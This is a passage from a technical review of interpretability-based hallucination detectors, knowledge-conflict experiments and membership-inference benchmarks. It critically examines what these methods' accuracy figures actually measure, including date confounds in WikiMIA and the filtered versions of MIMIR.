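To test whether the selected heads and networks affect the output, Sun and colleagues altered them in Llama-2-7B, using answers that the documents supported. In one experiment, they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. In another, they multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. As controls, they made the same changes to other heads in the same layers and to networks in neighbouring layers.

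Interfering with the selected components affected the probability of the supported answers significantly more than interfering with the controls, so these components evidently matter when the model writes a supported answer. The experiment does not show that ordinary errors arise in the same way, since a tenfold increase is probably far outside the networks' normal range.

Sun and colleagues also looked at where the model attended when it made errors. They divided each document into parts and found the part that received the highest average attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. GPT-4o judged that this part contained the information the answer conflicted with in 77.5% of cases. Most errors therefore seem to have occurred because the model lost information that its heads had attended to, and the other 22.5% because the heads attended to the wrong place.

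This is a serious problem for any method that treats attention to the document as evidence of its use. With the misprinted report, the heads may attend to "1987" while later layers produce "1980", and an attention score would then link the remembered year to the report. The context score can detect some of these cases because it compares the attended tokens with the output. However, the experiment identified only the part with the most attention, which could be a small share of the total, so attention to the document as a whole may still have been lower during errors.

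Sun and colleagues also compared the knowledge scores of hallucinated answers with those of supported answers that Llama-2-7B could give without the document. These supported answers had lower scores. A high score is therefore not simply a sign of recall, and an answer can score low even when the model could give it without the document.

One likely reason is that when a well-known fact also appears in the document, it is already the leading candidate before the late feed-forward networks run, so they have little to change. But the known answers were also the correct ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of knowledge with that of correctness. Comparing supported answers that the model knew with supported answers it did not know would separate the two.

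### Later versions of the two scores

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on ReDeEP's scores from every head and layer. They took 448 context scores and 28 knowledge scores from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as it answered questions about companies' financial reports. They found no correlation in this model between a head's tendency to copy and its usefulness for detection, so ReDeEP's way of choosing heads may not work outside the Llama family.

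The labels came from an existing detection program, and Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of two language models agreed with the program. The best classifier had an F1 of 77% on individual sentences. It flagged a whole answer if any sentence seemed unsupported. This caught 90% of the unsupported answers, but 36% of the flags were false alarms. Its F1 on whole answers was 75%, compared with 84% for GPT-5 as a judge. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model whose internal signals the classifier used, had an F1 of 32% when asked to judge the answers directly.

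Tan and colleagues then had Qwen3-0.6B read answers by GPT-4.1 mini, whose internal signals they could not access. The F1 was again 75%, close to GPT-5's 77%. This helps find unsupported statements, but the knowledge scores now describe how the small model processes GPT-4.1 mini's text, so they cannot show what GPT-4.1 mini had retained. The similar result suggests that the classifier mainly measures how well an answer fits the document. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports signs that ReDeEP's knowledge score is less informative when a model reads text it did not write.

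To make both scores less dependent on exact wording, *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) calculates them from semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. A linear classifier called a probe estimates this entropy from a single hidden state. The context score compares the estimated entropy at the current token with that at the document tokens it attends to. The knowledge score is the change in estimated entropy across a feed-forward network.

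In tests on three models and two datasets, these changes raised ReDeEP's AUC by at most 0.025 and lowered it very slightly in one case. The scores now describe uncertainty about meaning, so they measure recall even less directly.

### A detector for unfamiliar models

Lookback Lens learns a weight for each numbered head, but heads with the same number do different things in different models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one unsupported token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions across the two models correlated at only 0.04.

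LEMON, published in October 2026, avoids this problem with a graph neural network. Each token is a node, and each link between two tokens carries the attention weights of all the heads. The better of its two versions applies the same calculation to every head, so it does not require identifying what each head does. It also uses the probability of each output token.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, using each of the six as the test model in turn. Its average AUC for individual tokens on RAGTruth's three tasks was 0.69. Token probabilities alone reached 0.60, and Lookback Lens reached 0.57 with a procedure that matched attention heads between models. Without that procedure, Lookback Lens and a hidden-state classifier were close to chance.

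Attention accounted for only part of LEMON's performance. The AUC was about 0.66 without token probabilities and about 0.65 with probabilities but no attention. The network adds 6% to 8% to the time Llama-2-13B takes to generate text, depending on the version, and can score each token as the model writes it. An AUC of 0.69 is too low for reliable decisions about single tokens, but the method needs no labelled examples from the new model.

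### Attention features and hidden states

Attention features are worth extracting only if they add information to the hidden states, which every run of a model produces anyway. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compare the two most directly in *FlashAttention with Statistics*. They used four Qwen3 models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to read answers by other models, and trained logistic regressions on the resulting signals. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the four models on three benchmarks. The last row gives the best of nine language models, of 4 to 9 billion parameters, that judged the answers directly.

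| Input to the classifier | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.56–0.57 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Attention sinks in all heads | 0.58–0.59 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Both | 0.53–0.60 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Best judge | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Neither kind of signal was clearly better. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best set of inputs included some attention features, but many of the differences were small. Adding attention features to hidden states gave a statistically significant improvement in four of the 12.

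The attention features in the table measure how much attention each head's strongest sinks receive. In every combination, they did better than seven simpler statistics from a few selected heads. A detector can therefore benefit from attention features without directly measuring how much attention the document receives.

Volodichev and colleagues also reduced the memory needed to extract these features by calculating the statistics alongside FlashAttention. For an answer of 785 tokens in an input of 7,200, this required an extra 23 megabytes, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for storing the attention weights. With Qwen3-8B, the extra running time fell from 16% at 2,000 tokens to 1.4% at 35,000.

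Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUC of up to 0.83 on RAGTruth, against 0.73 and 0.75 for ReDeEP. The ReDeEP figures match those published for answers by Llama-2-7B alone, whereas the new method scored answers by six models.

How well a detector works also depends on the size of the passage it checks. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found hidden states too weak to be useful for single tokens, although they work well for whole answers. Adding them to 33 features that did not use the model's internals reduced the AUC from 0.77–0.83 to 0.75–0.79. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check individual dates and names.

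### What the detectors learned to find

A detector learns to predict the labels it is trained on. In RAGTruth and the Lookback Lens data, those labels record only whether the document supports a statement. The table shows how statements with different origins are labelled.

| Origin of the statement | What the document contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The document | The same information | Supported |
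| Memory | The same information | Supported |
| Memory | Conflicting information | Unsupported |
| Memory | Nothing on the subject | Unsupported |
| Invention | Nothing on the subject | Unsupported |
| A misreading of the document | Conflicting information | Unsupported |

If a model writes the date of smallpox eradication from memory and the report also gives that date, the correct output for these detectors is "supported". Training therefore teaches them to ignore whatever distinguishes this case from real use of the report. The unsupported class includes inventions and misreadings, which may not involve recall.

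Results from detectors that see only text support the same conclusion. Parchiev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to judge answers from the document, the question and the answer. On the three RAGTruth tasks it had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.93, while the best classifiers on the same model's hidden states reached 0.83 to 0.88. The judge could do well without access to the internal signals of the models that wrote the answers because whether a document supports an answer depends on the two texts, whereas whether a model recalled the answer depends on how it produced it.

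Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON on questions that models had answered without any document. All the content of these answers came from the weights or the question, so a detector that measured only memory use would probably have scored true and false statements similarly. LEMON separated them with an average AUC of 0.68, almost as high as with documents. It must therefore rely at least partly on signs of error that are unrelated to neglect of the context.

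None of these evaluations tested whether the detectors find reproduced training text, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues list memorisation among the tasks still to try. With the existing labels, the detectors may do poorly at this task. LEMON and many other detectors use token probabilities, and low probabilities are a common sign of error. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that recited passages have unusually high probabilities, so such a detector may well rate a word-for-word recitation as safe.

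## Telling the source when memory and the document compete or agree

Labelling statements by their source requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers, including Abbas and colleagues, usually give a model a document that contradicts what it learned in training, so that its answer shows which source it used. This method works only when the document and the model's memory disagree.

### Building a conflict

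In the simplest conflict test, researchers tell a model that the capital of Poland is London and then ask it for the capital of Poland. If the model answers "London", the answer counts as coming from the context, and if it answers "Warsaw", as coming from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) made 47,299 such prompts by pairing 218 countries with each other's capitals, and tested 31 models on them.

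The test is informative only if the model has stored an answer that the document contradicts. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) treats whatever a model answers without a document as its parametric knowledge, even if the answer is false. Results can be misleading if the model's answer without a document isn't checked first. Small models in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues almost never gave a remembered author instead of the one named in the prompt, but many of them could not name any of the authors without a prompt to copy from.

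The false value also has to replace every copy of the true one. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of the retrieved passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the original year. Depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the answers they had attributed to memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rate at which they attributed answers to memory.

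In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included both the document's number and the memorised one, with an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these 140 answers as following the document, which gives the 13.3% rate of answering from memory quoted earlier. Excluding them would raise that rate to 20%. Human readers also found such answers hard to classify. The majority view of three annotators matched the automatic labels for 83% of a sample, and most disagreements concerned answers that repeated the document's value while objecting to it.

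### What decides the outcome

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compared three situations. In the first, the model saw only a false one-sentence document and a question. In the second, it answered the question, then saw the document in a later message and answered again. In the third, it was prompted to use its own knowledge and not the document. The questions were about facts such as who directed a film, and the study used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false document.

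| Model | Document only, obscure | Document only, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

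The instruction had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. Most models were less likely to follow it if they had already answered the question, especially for well-known subjects, but this required a real earlier answer in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the document 84% of the time when its earlier answer was in the conversation, and 98% of the time when the prompt only described that answer.

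The figures for obscure subjects are weaker evidence about memory than they appear. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of all questions correctly, so many of the answers they gave up were probably guesses. When the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the document for 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. DeepSeek's low figures also need careful interpretation, because about a quarter of its second answers matched neither source.

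How convincing the document is also matters. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. In the first, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, and in the second, they followed the document about 96% of the time. The first experiment swapped a name in an existing passage, which can leave clues that something is wrong, while the second used fluent passages written for the purpose. Jeripity Venkata did not directly test whether this explains the difference, but the explanation fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage raised the probability of the document's answer in all 31 models.

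A claim's stated reliability has a similar effect. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B claims, such as that the grass is purple, worded either as definite or as unverified rumours. The model followed the definite versions 90% of the time and the rumours 14% of the time.

Other influences are harder to predict. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models generally rely more on memory, but further training after pretraining raised the share of remembered capitals by 41 percentage points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context-based answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral-3 family. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the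 share of remembered answers by 95 points. A rate measured with one kind of prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model will use memory with another.

### Heads that switch roles

If some attention heads always carried information from memory and others always from the document, a program could compare the two groups to tell which source the model was using. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reported "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers, and showed that removing one kind makes a model rely more on the other source. It also noted that these heads may have other functions.

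Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head can favour memory with one prompt and the document with another. They removed individual heads from a small Gemma model while it answered questions about capitals. Using a prompt with a single false sentence, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer, by 0.11 to 0.18. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent false paragraph, removing two of these heads still raised that probability slightly, but removing the other two lowered it by 0.17 and 0.13.

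Heads also interact. With the false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head that helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that the same head can carry information from both memory and the document, and that its effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it. This is a problem for Lookback Lens and AT2, which give each head a fixed weight. Training them on several kinds of document should help, since Li and colleagues did find some heads that worked consistently.

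Attention may also affect the choice of source before the model starts to write. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that accept text and images. They gave the models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name and a question. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. Restoring the normal outputs of the feed-forward networks at those tokens largely undid the shift. Attention to the conflicting text therefore seems to stop these networks from recalling the usual facts.

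When a picture replaces the name, the models appear to recognise the subject too late for this to happen. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for 2% of buildings named in the text and 83% of those shown in a picture. A program that reads attention only at the output tokens would miss this earlier step. The order of the prompt could also matter, because the tokens of a question placed before the document cannot attend to it.

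### When both sources say the same thing

Documents rarely contradict what a model has learned about well-known facts. Suppose the vaccination report correctly gives 1980 and the model also remembers that year. The table shows what three hypothetical models would write.

| Imaginary model | Report says 1980 | Report removed | Report edited to say 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the report's year if there is one | 1980 | 1980 | 1987 |
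| Always uses memory | 1980 | 1980 | 1980 |
| Copies the report's year unless it contradicts memory | 1980 | 1980 | 1980 |

Given the original report, all three models write the same year, although the first and third take it from the report and the second takes it from memory. Removing the report doesn't change their answers, so the year could have a context sensitivity near zero for all three. Editing the report identifies the first model but doesn't distinguish the second from the third. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test would attribute the third model's answer to memory even if the model normally uses the document.

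It is also unclear whether there is always a single source. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses a standard philosophical example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. Taking away one rock makes no difference, so a test that removes one cause at a time would find that neither rock broke the bottle. But if one rock arrives first, that rock broke the bottle and the other was only a backup. Mueller is writing about the parts of a neural network, but the same distinction applies to documents and memory. In the first imaginary model, the report is the source and memory is the backup. If the report and memory both contribute at once, there is no single source.

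Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model, and that causes usually add up. Even causes that add up can be hard to see in the probabilities. Suppose the report and the memory each add 4 to the model's score for "1980" before the softmax, and the only alternative scores 0.

| Sources available | Score for "1980" | Probability of "1980" |
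|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Either one alone | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The report supplies half of the score, but removing it lowers the log-probability by only 0.018. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by half, from 8 to 4. In the earlier example, the report raised the probability of "1980" from 0.95 to 0.98, a token score of 0.03, but it raised the odds from 19:1 to 49:1. Log-odds are therefore more sensitive for facts that a model knows well. They do not help when the model uses memory only if the report is missing, because removing the report may then leave the odds unchanged too.

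Researchers can still estimate how much memory helps on average. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs documents about real facts with fictitious versions, where memory is no help. Models more often succeeded on the real version and failed on the fictitious one than the reverse. Memory therefore probably helps when the documents are real, but this comparison cannot show whether a particular answer came from memory or from the document.

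### Training on cases with only one possible source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by building examples in which only one source was available. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply a name that appeared in the passage from memory alone. If it could, they deleted the name, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two cases apart from the model's hidden states.

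A logistic regression on the hidden states at the first word of the answer reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of this result. On prompts where memory and the document conflict, the logistic regression reached 0.77 to 0.81 without any training on conflicts, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for earlier classifiers trained on them. Abbas and colleagues could not tell the sources apart using output probabilities measured with the documents present, but they did not test hidden states, which may contain information that the probabilities lack.

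Brink and colleagues also applied their classifier to questions that the models could answer either from memory or from a supplied paragraph. It attributed 87.1% of the answers to the paragraph, so it does not merely detect whether the model knows the fact. But it could be responding to the presence of the answer in the prompt, since every example from context in its training data had the answer there. When the answer appeared in an unrelated paragraph, accuracy fell to 72%. The 87.1% figure is therefore plausible, but it cannot be checked because no labels show which source the models used.

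Even an accurate classifier may detect information that the model does not use. Shih and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that showed almost perfectly whether a prompt presented a claim as reliable, even when tested on a different set of facts. Changing the prompt's wording changed how often the model followed the claim by 45 to 49 percentage points, but altering the hidden state along that direction in a single layer changed it by at most 4. Swapping values in eight layers, along directions found on the same task, had a much larger effect, so the model does use such information in some form.

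### Computational Reality Monitoring

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a method called Computational Reality Monitoring for cases where the document and the model's memory agree. The name comes from psychology, where reality monitoring means telling memories of real events from imagined ones. The method compares the model's hidden states with and without the document, assuming that a document seen in training will change them differently from a new one.

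For each test passage, the model continues the text twice, once with the full passage in the prompt and once without it. In each selected layer $\ell$, the program takes the hidden state at the last token with the passage, $h_\ell^c$, and without it, $h_\ell^0$. It then measures how far the difference between them points in a chosen direction $v_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell=\langle h_\ell^c-h_\ell^0,\;v_\ell\rangle$$

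LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. The direction $v$ is the first principal component of the differences, the line along which they vary most across 100 calibration passages. If $v$ is (0.8, 0.6), a difference of (4, 3) gives a shift of 5, while a difference of (3, −4) gives 0, although both have length 5. Each layer gets one number, for roughly 10 to 23 layers depending on the model.

A logistic regression combines these numbers with measures of how much the document changed the generated text and the token probabilities. Removing the additional measures changed the average AUC by only 0.003.

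The main test used 250 WikiMIA passages per model. Half were from Wikipedia before March 2017, which the models had probably seen, and half were from after February 2018, which Yu and colleagues treated as unseen. The table compares the AUCs with those of two simpler approaches: the best of three measures based on the passage's probability, and a classifier that uses the model's final hidden state for the passage alone.

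| Model | Computational Reality Monitoring | Probability of the passage | Hidden state of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
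| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Comparing the two conditions helped for the Mistral and Qwen models but not for Llama, where the passage's own hidden state was more informative. The most useful layer also varied by model, from layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B to layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Older and newer passages may differ in subject as well as in whether the model saw them. To control for this, Yu and colleagues matched each older passage with the most similar newer one and repeated the test on three models. The AUCs were 0.92 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, all within 0.06 of the results with random pairs. For Mistral-7B, the control reduced the AUC of a rival measure, the length of the difference between the hidden states, from 0.93 to 0.58, so that measure had probably been detecting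 differences in subject.

However, the matching was loose, with an average similarity of 0.51 compared with 0.32 for random pairs. It also did not remove differences due to date, a weakness of WikiMIA covered in "What the accuracy figures were measured on". BookMIA compares excerpts from books inside and outside a known training collection. On this benchmark, the AUCs for the same three models were 0.84 to 0.97 when they continued the text and 0.96 to 0.98 when they answered a question about it. On a third benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance.

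Yu and colleagues also compared their method with attention flow, which here means the average attention from the last token to the document in each layer. The logit lens in the table measures how much the document changes the word probabilities decoded from each layer.

| Model | Attention flow | Logit lens | Latent trajectory shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.957 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.846 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
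| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.825 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Mean | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.910 |

The new method's lead depends on its score for Llama-3.1-8B, which Yu and colleagues report as 0.957 in this comparison but 0.778 in their main results. With the lower score, the method's mean would be 0.850, slightly below the logit lens's mean. Attention did best on Mistral-7B, so simple attention scores may contain much of the same information in some models.

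All these figures measure how well the methods recognise documents that were probably in the training data. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not identify the source of an individual answer. For example, if the vaccination report was written last week, the method should classify the report as unseen, even if the model wrote "1980" from memory.

To close this gap, Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force a model to use either the document or its memory. The examples by Brink and colleagues are of this kind. Their labels are reliable because only one source was available, but for the same reason they don't cover cases where either source could have supplied the answer.

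## What the accuracy figures were measured on

An accuracy figure measures how well a detector predicts a set of labels, so its meaning depends on what the labels represent. In some test sets, the labels mark statements that a document does not support. In others, they mark texts that were in the training data or passages that a model can complete word for word, and in only a few do they mark where an answer came from.

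| Detector | What the label marks | Models | Data | Tests recall in ordinary use with a supplied document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Unsupported statement | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | News summaries, answers from documents | No: recall has no label |
| ReDeEP | Unsupported statement | Llama 2 and 3, 7B to 13B | RAGTruth, Dolly (AC) | No: recall has no label |
| LEMON | Unsupported or false statement | Six open models | RAGTruth, questions without documents | No: recall has no label |
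| Image classifier by Dentan and colleagues | Passage the model can complete | Pythia, 2.8B to 12B | The Pile | No: no document |
| AttenMIA, by Zaree and colleagues | Text in the training data | Open models, 1.4B to 66B | WikiMIA, MIMIR | No: no document |
| memTrace, by Makhija and colleagues | Text in the training data | Open models, 70M to 7B | WikiMIA, BookMIA, MIMIR | No: no document |
| Computational Reality Monitoring, by Yu and colleagues | Supplied document in the training data | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 7B to 32B | WikiMIA, BookMIA, MIMIR | No: the source of the output is unknown |
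| Hidden-state classifier by Brink and colleagues | Name recalled from the weights | Three models, 7B to 8B | Wikipedia passages | Partly: only one source is available |
| Probability measures by Abbas and colleagues | Original number kept after an edit | Six models, 0.5B to 15B | Retrieved passages | Partly: only when memory and document conflict |

None of these tests covers the usual situation, in which the model may remember what the document contains and nobody has edited or deleted anything.

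Word-for-word completion comes closest to recall, because the model demonstrably produces the training text. Zaree and colleagues also tested AttenMIA on 14,000 continuations that GPT-2 wrote from openings of 5 to 10 tokens taken from web pages. AttenMIA's score correlated at 0.48 with how closely a continuation matched the original page, compared with 0.32 for the best of seven measures based on probability or compression. However, they calculated these correlations from only the 1,000 closest and 1,000 least close matches, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation. One of their two examples of a successful detection is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue without having memorised that page.

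Membership labels are a less direct measure of recall, partly because they apply only to exact text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages with others of similar meaning. At the same threshold, two standard methods flagged 10% of unseen passages as training data but only 2% to 8% of these near copies.

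### The date problem in WikiMIA

All three membership detectors in the table were tested on WikiMIA. Its training texts come from pre-2017 Wikipedia event pages, and its unseen texts come from pages from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a program can tell the two groups apart without using a language model.

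The first program extracted every date from a passage and classified the passage as a training text if all the dates were before 2023. It found 52.3% of the training texts with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second program looked only at which words a passage contained. After learning from 80% of the passages, it found 94.7% of the training texts in the remaining 20%. The best published method that did use a language model had found 43.2% at the same false-alarm rate.

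Duan and colleagues showed the problem by changing the unseen texts and keeping the model the same. When the training and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, the best of five methods had an AUC of 0.58 on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The same method reached 0.80 when the unseen articles were from August 2023 or later. These newer articles also shared less wording with the training data, which contained an average of 14% of their seven-word sequences, compared with more than 30% for the original unseen articles.

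Even small differences between texts can reveal which ones were in the training data. Das and colleagues used such differences to beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined. One dataset compares physics, mathematics and computing papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's template. Another compares old books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added before and after February 2019. The library had changed the ending of its web links from ".htm" to ".html", and short strings of this kind identified 55% of the training books at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 19% for the best earlier method.

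The problem has persisted in newer benchmarks. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied a similar check to several recent text and image datasets and found severe differences between the groups in most of them. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) still defends the use of WikiMIA, arguing that telling training texts from newer texts has practical value, and Duan and colleagues agree that this is a realistic task. But success at this task is not evidence that the model remembers a text, and anyone who only wants to know whether a text is older than a model can check its date.

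The blind baselines do not prove that the attention-based detectors rely on dates, but these detectors are especially exposed to the problem because they are trained on labelled passages from the same benchmark. Attention weights depend on the words in a passage, so a classifier trained on the weights can learn any difference in wording between the groups. Most of the older methods in the comparisons apply a fixed formula to the text's probability, so they cannot learn these differences. AttenMIA's AUC of 0.99 on the shortest WikiMIA passages may therefore be partly due to training on the labels. A fair comparison would include a classifier trained on the same labels using only the words.

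BookMIA has the same flaw, since its unseen texts come from books first published in 2023 or later. Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 from word counts alone, and 0.80 when no author appeared in both the training and test portions. Computational Reality Monitoring scored 0.84, 0.91 and 0.97 on its three models when they continued BookMIA excerpts, so only the 0.97 clearly exceeds the 0.91 from word counts.

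### How MIMIR avoids the problem, and how filtering brings it back

Duan and colleagues built MIMIR from the Pile, whose creators had set aside part of it as a test set. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) explains that shuffling the texts before this split avoids a large difference between the training and test texts. For each of seven sources, MIMIR takes training texts from the part used for training and unseen texts from the test set. It excludes documents of 100 words or fewer and cuts the rest to at most 200 words. For a model trained on the Pile, the two groups should differ only in whether the model saw them.

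On this benchmark, the five older methods were hardly better than guessing. For models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, every AUC was below 0.6 except on code from GitHub, where the best was 0.72. Duan and colleagues suggest that a text leaves little trace when a model sees it about once among billions of others. They also point out that unseen texts contain many phrases from the training data, which makes them harder to tell apart from texts the model has seen.

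To study this second explanation, Duan and colleagues removed unseen texts that overlapped heavily with training texts. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three versions of MIMIR with different limits on overlap. In the strictest, at most 20% of an unseen text's seven-word sequences may occur in the training texts. With this filter, the AUC of a simple measure based on the text's probability rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on medical papers. The filter keeps the unseen texts that are least like the training data, so the unseen and training texts again differ in content. Duan and colleagues say they are not recommending it for benchmarks.

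A result "on MIMIR" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used. Zaree and colleagues do not name the version they used for AttenMIA, but their results for older methods offer a clue. The table gives AUCs for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures both give results based on the probability of the text. The first column is for the original MIMIR, and the second is from the comparison with AttenMIA.

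| Source of the texts | Probability, original MIMIR | Probability, AttenMIA comparison | AttenMIA | Detected by AttenMIA at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Medical papers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 64% |
| arXiv papers | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 55% |
| Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 21% |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 19% |
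| General web pages | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 6% |

The same simple measure does much better in the second column, which suggests that AttenMIA's results come from one of the filtered versions. The Pythia model in the first column was trained on deduplicated data, but this probably explains little of the difference. When Zaree and colleagues compared models trained with and without duplicates, using two of the sources, the AUCs differed by at most 0.03.

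AttenMIA also does best on the sources where the simple measure does best, as one would expect if its classifier had mostly learned differences between the texts. However, a real trace of training could also raise both figures. Differences between the texts probably affect the results for general web pages least, because the simple measure stays close to 0.5 there. On those pages, AttenMIA has an AUC of 0.71 but detects only 6% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

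Makhija and colleagues used a version with a looser limit, which allows up to 80% overlap in 13-word sequences. On Wikipedia, medical papers and Hacker News, memTrace appeared stronger, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.90 compared with 0.49 to 0.54 for the text's probability.

The results for LLaMA-7B make this hard to accept as evidence of membership. Meta trained that model on its own collection, so the Pile's division into training and test texts should not affect its results. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* uses MIMIR only with models trained on the original Pile for this reason. Yet of the seven models that Makhija and colleagues tested, LLaMA-7B had the highest AUC on Wikipedia (0.90), Hacker News (0.85) and GitHub (0.78). Something other than membership must separate the two groups of texts, at least for this model. It could be the filter,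 which removes only unseen texts, or a difference in how the researchers prepared the data.

### Computational Reality Monitoring on MIMIR

Computational Reality Monitoring, which compares a model's hidden states with and without a document, did no better than chance on MIMIR. For the three models Yu and colleagues tested, the AUCs were 0.49 to 0.55 when the model continued a passage and 0.49 to 0.52 when it answered a question. With 250 passages in each group, guessing would usually give an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.

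Yu and colleagues attribute their classifier's failure to the benchmark. They say its training texts are Pile documents and its unseen texts are Wikipedia and patent documents, so membership cannot be separated from the kind of document. This contradicts Duan and colleagues, who describe drawing both groups from the same source. It would also be a strange reason for failure, because the classifier learns from labelled examples and a difference in document type between the two groups should make its task easier.

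A more likely explanation is that the labels are wrong for these models. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and the Mistral model are not Pile models, and their developers probably trained them on most of Wikipedia. If a model was trained on both halves of MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, there is no difference in membership to find, and an AUC of 0.5 is the correct result. The test would then be no evidence for or against the method.

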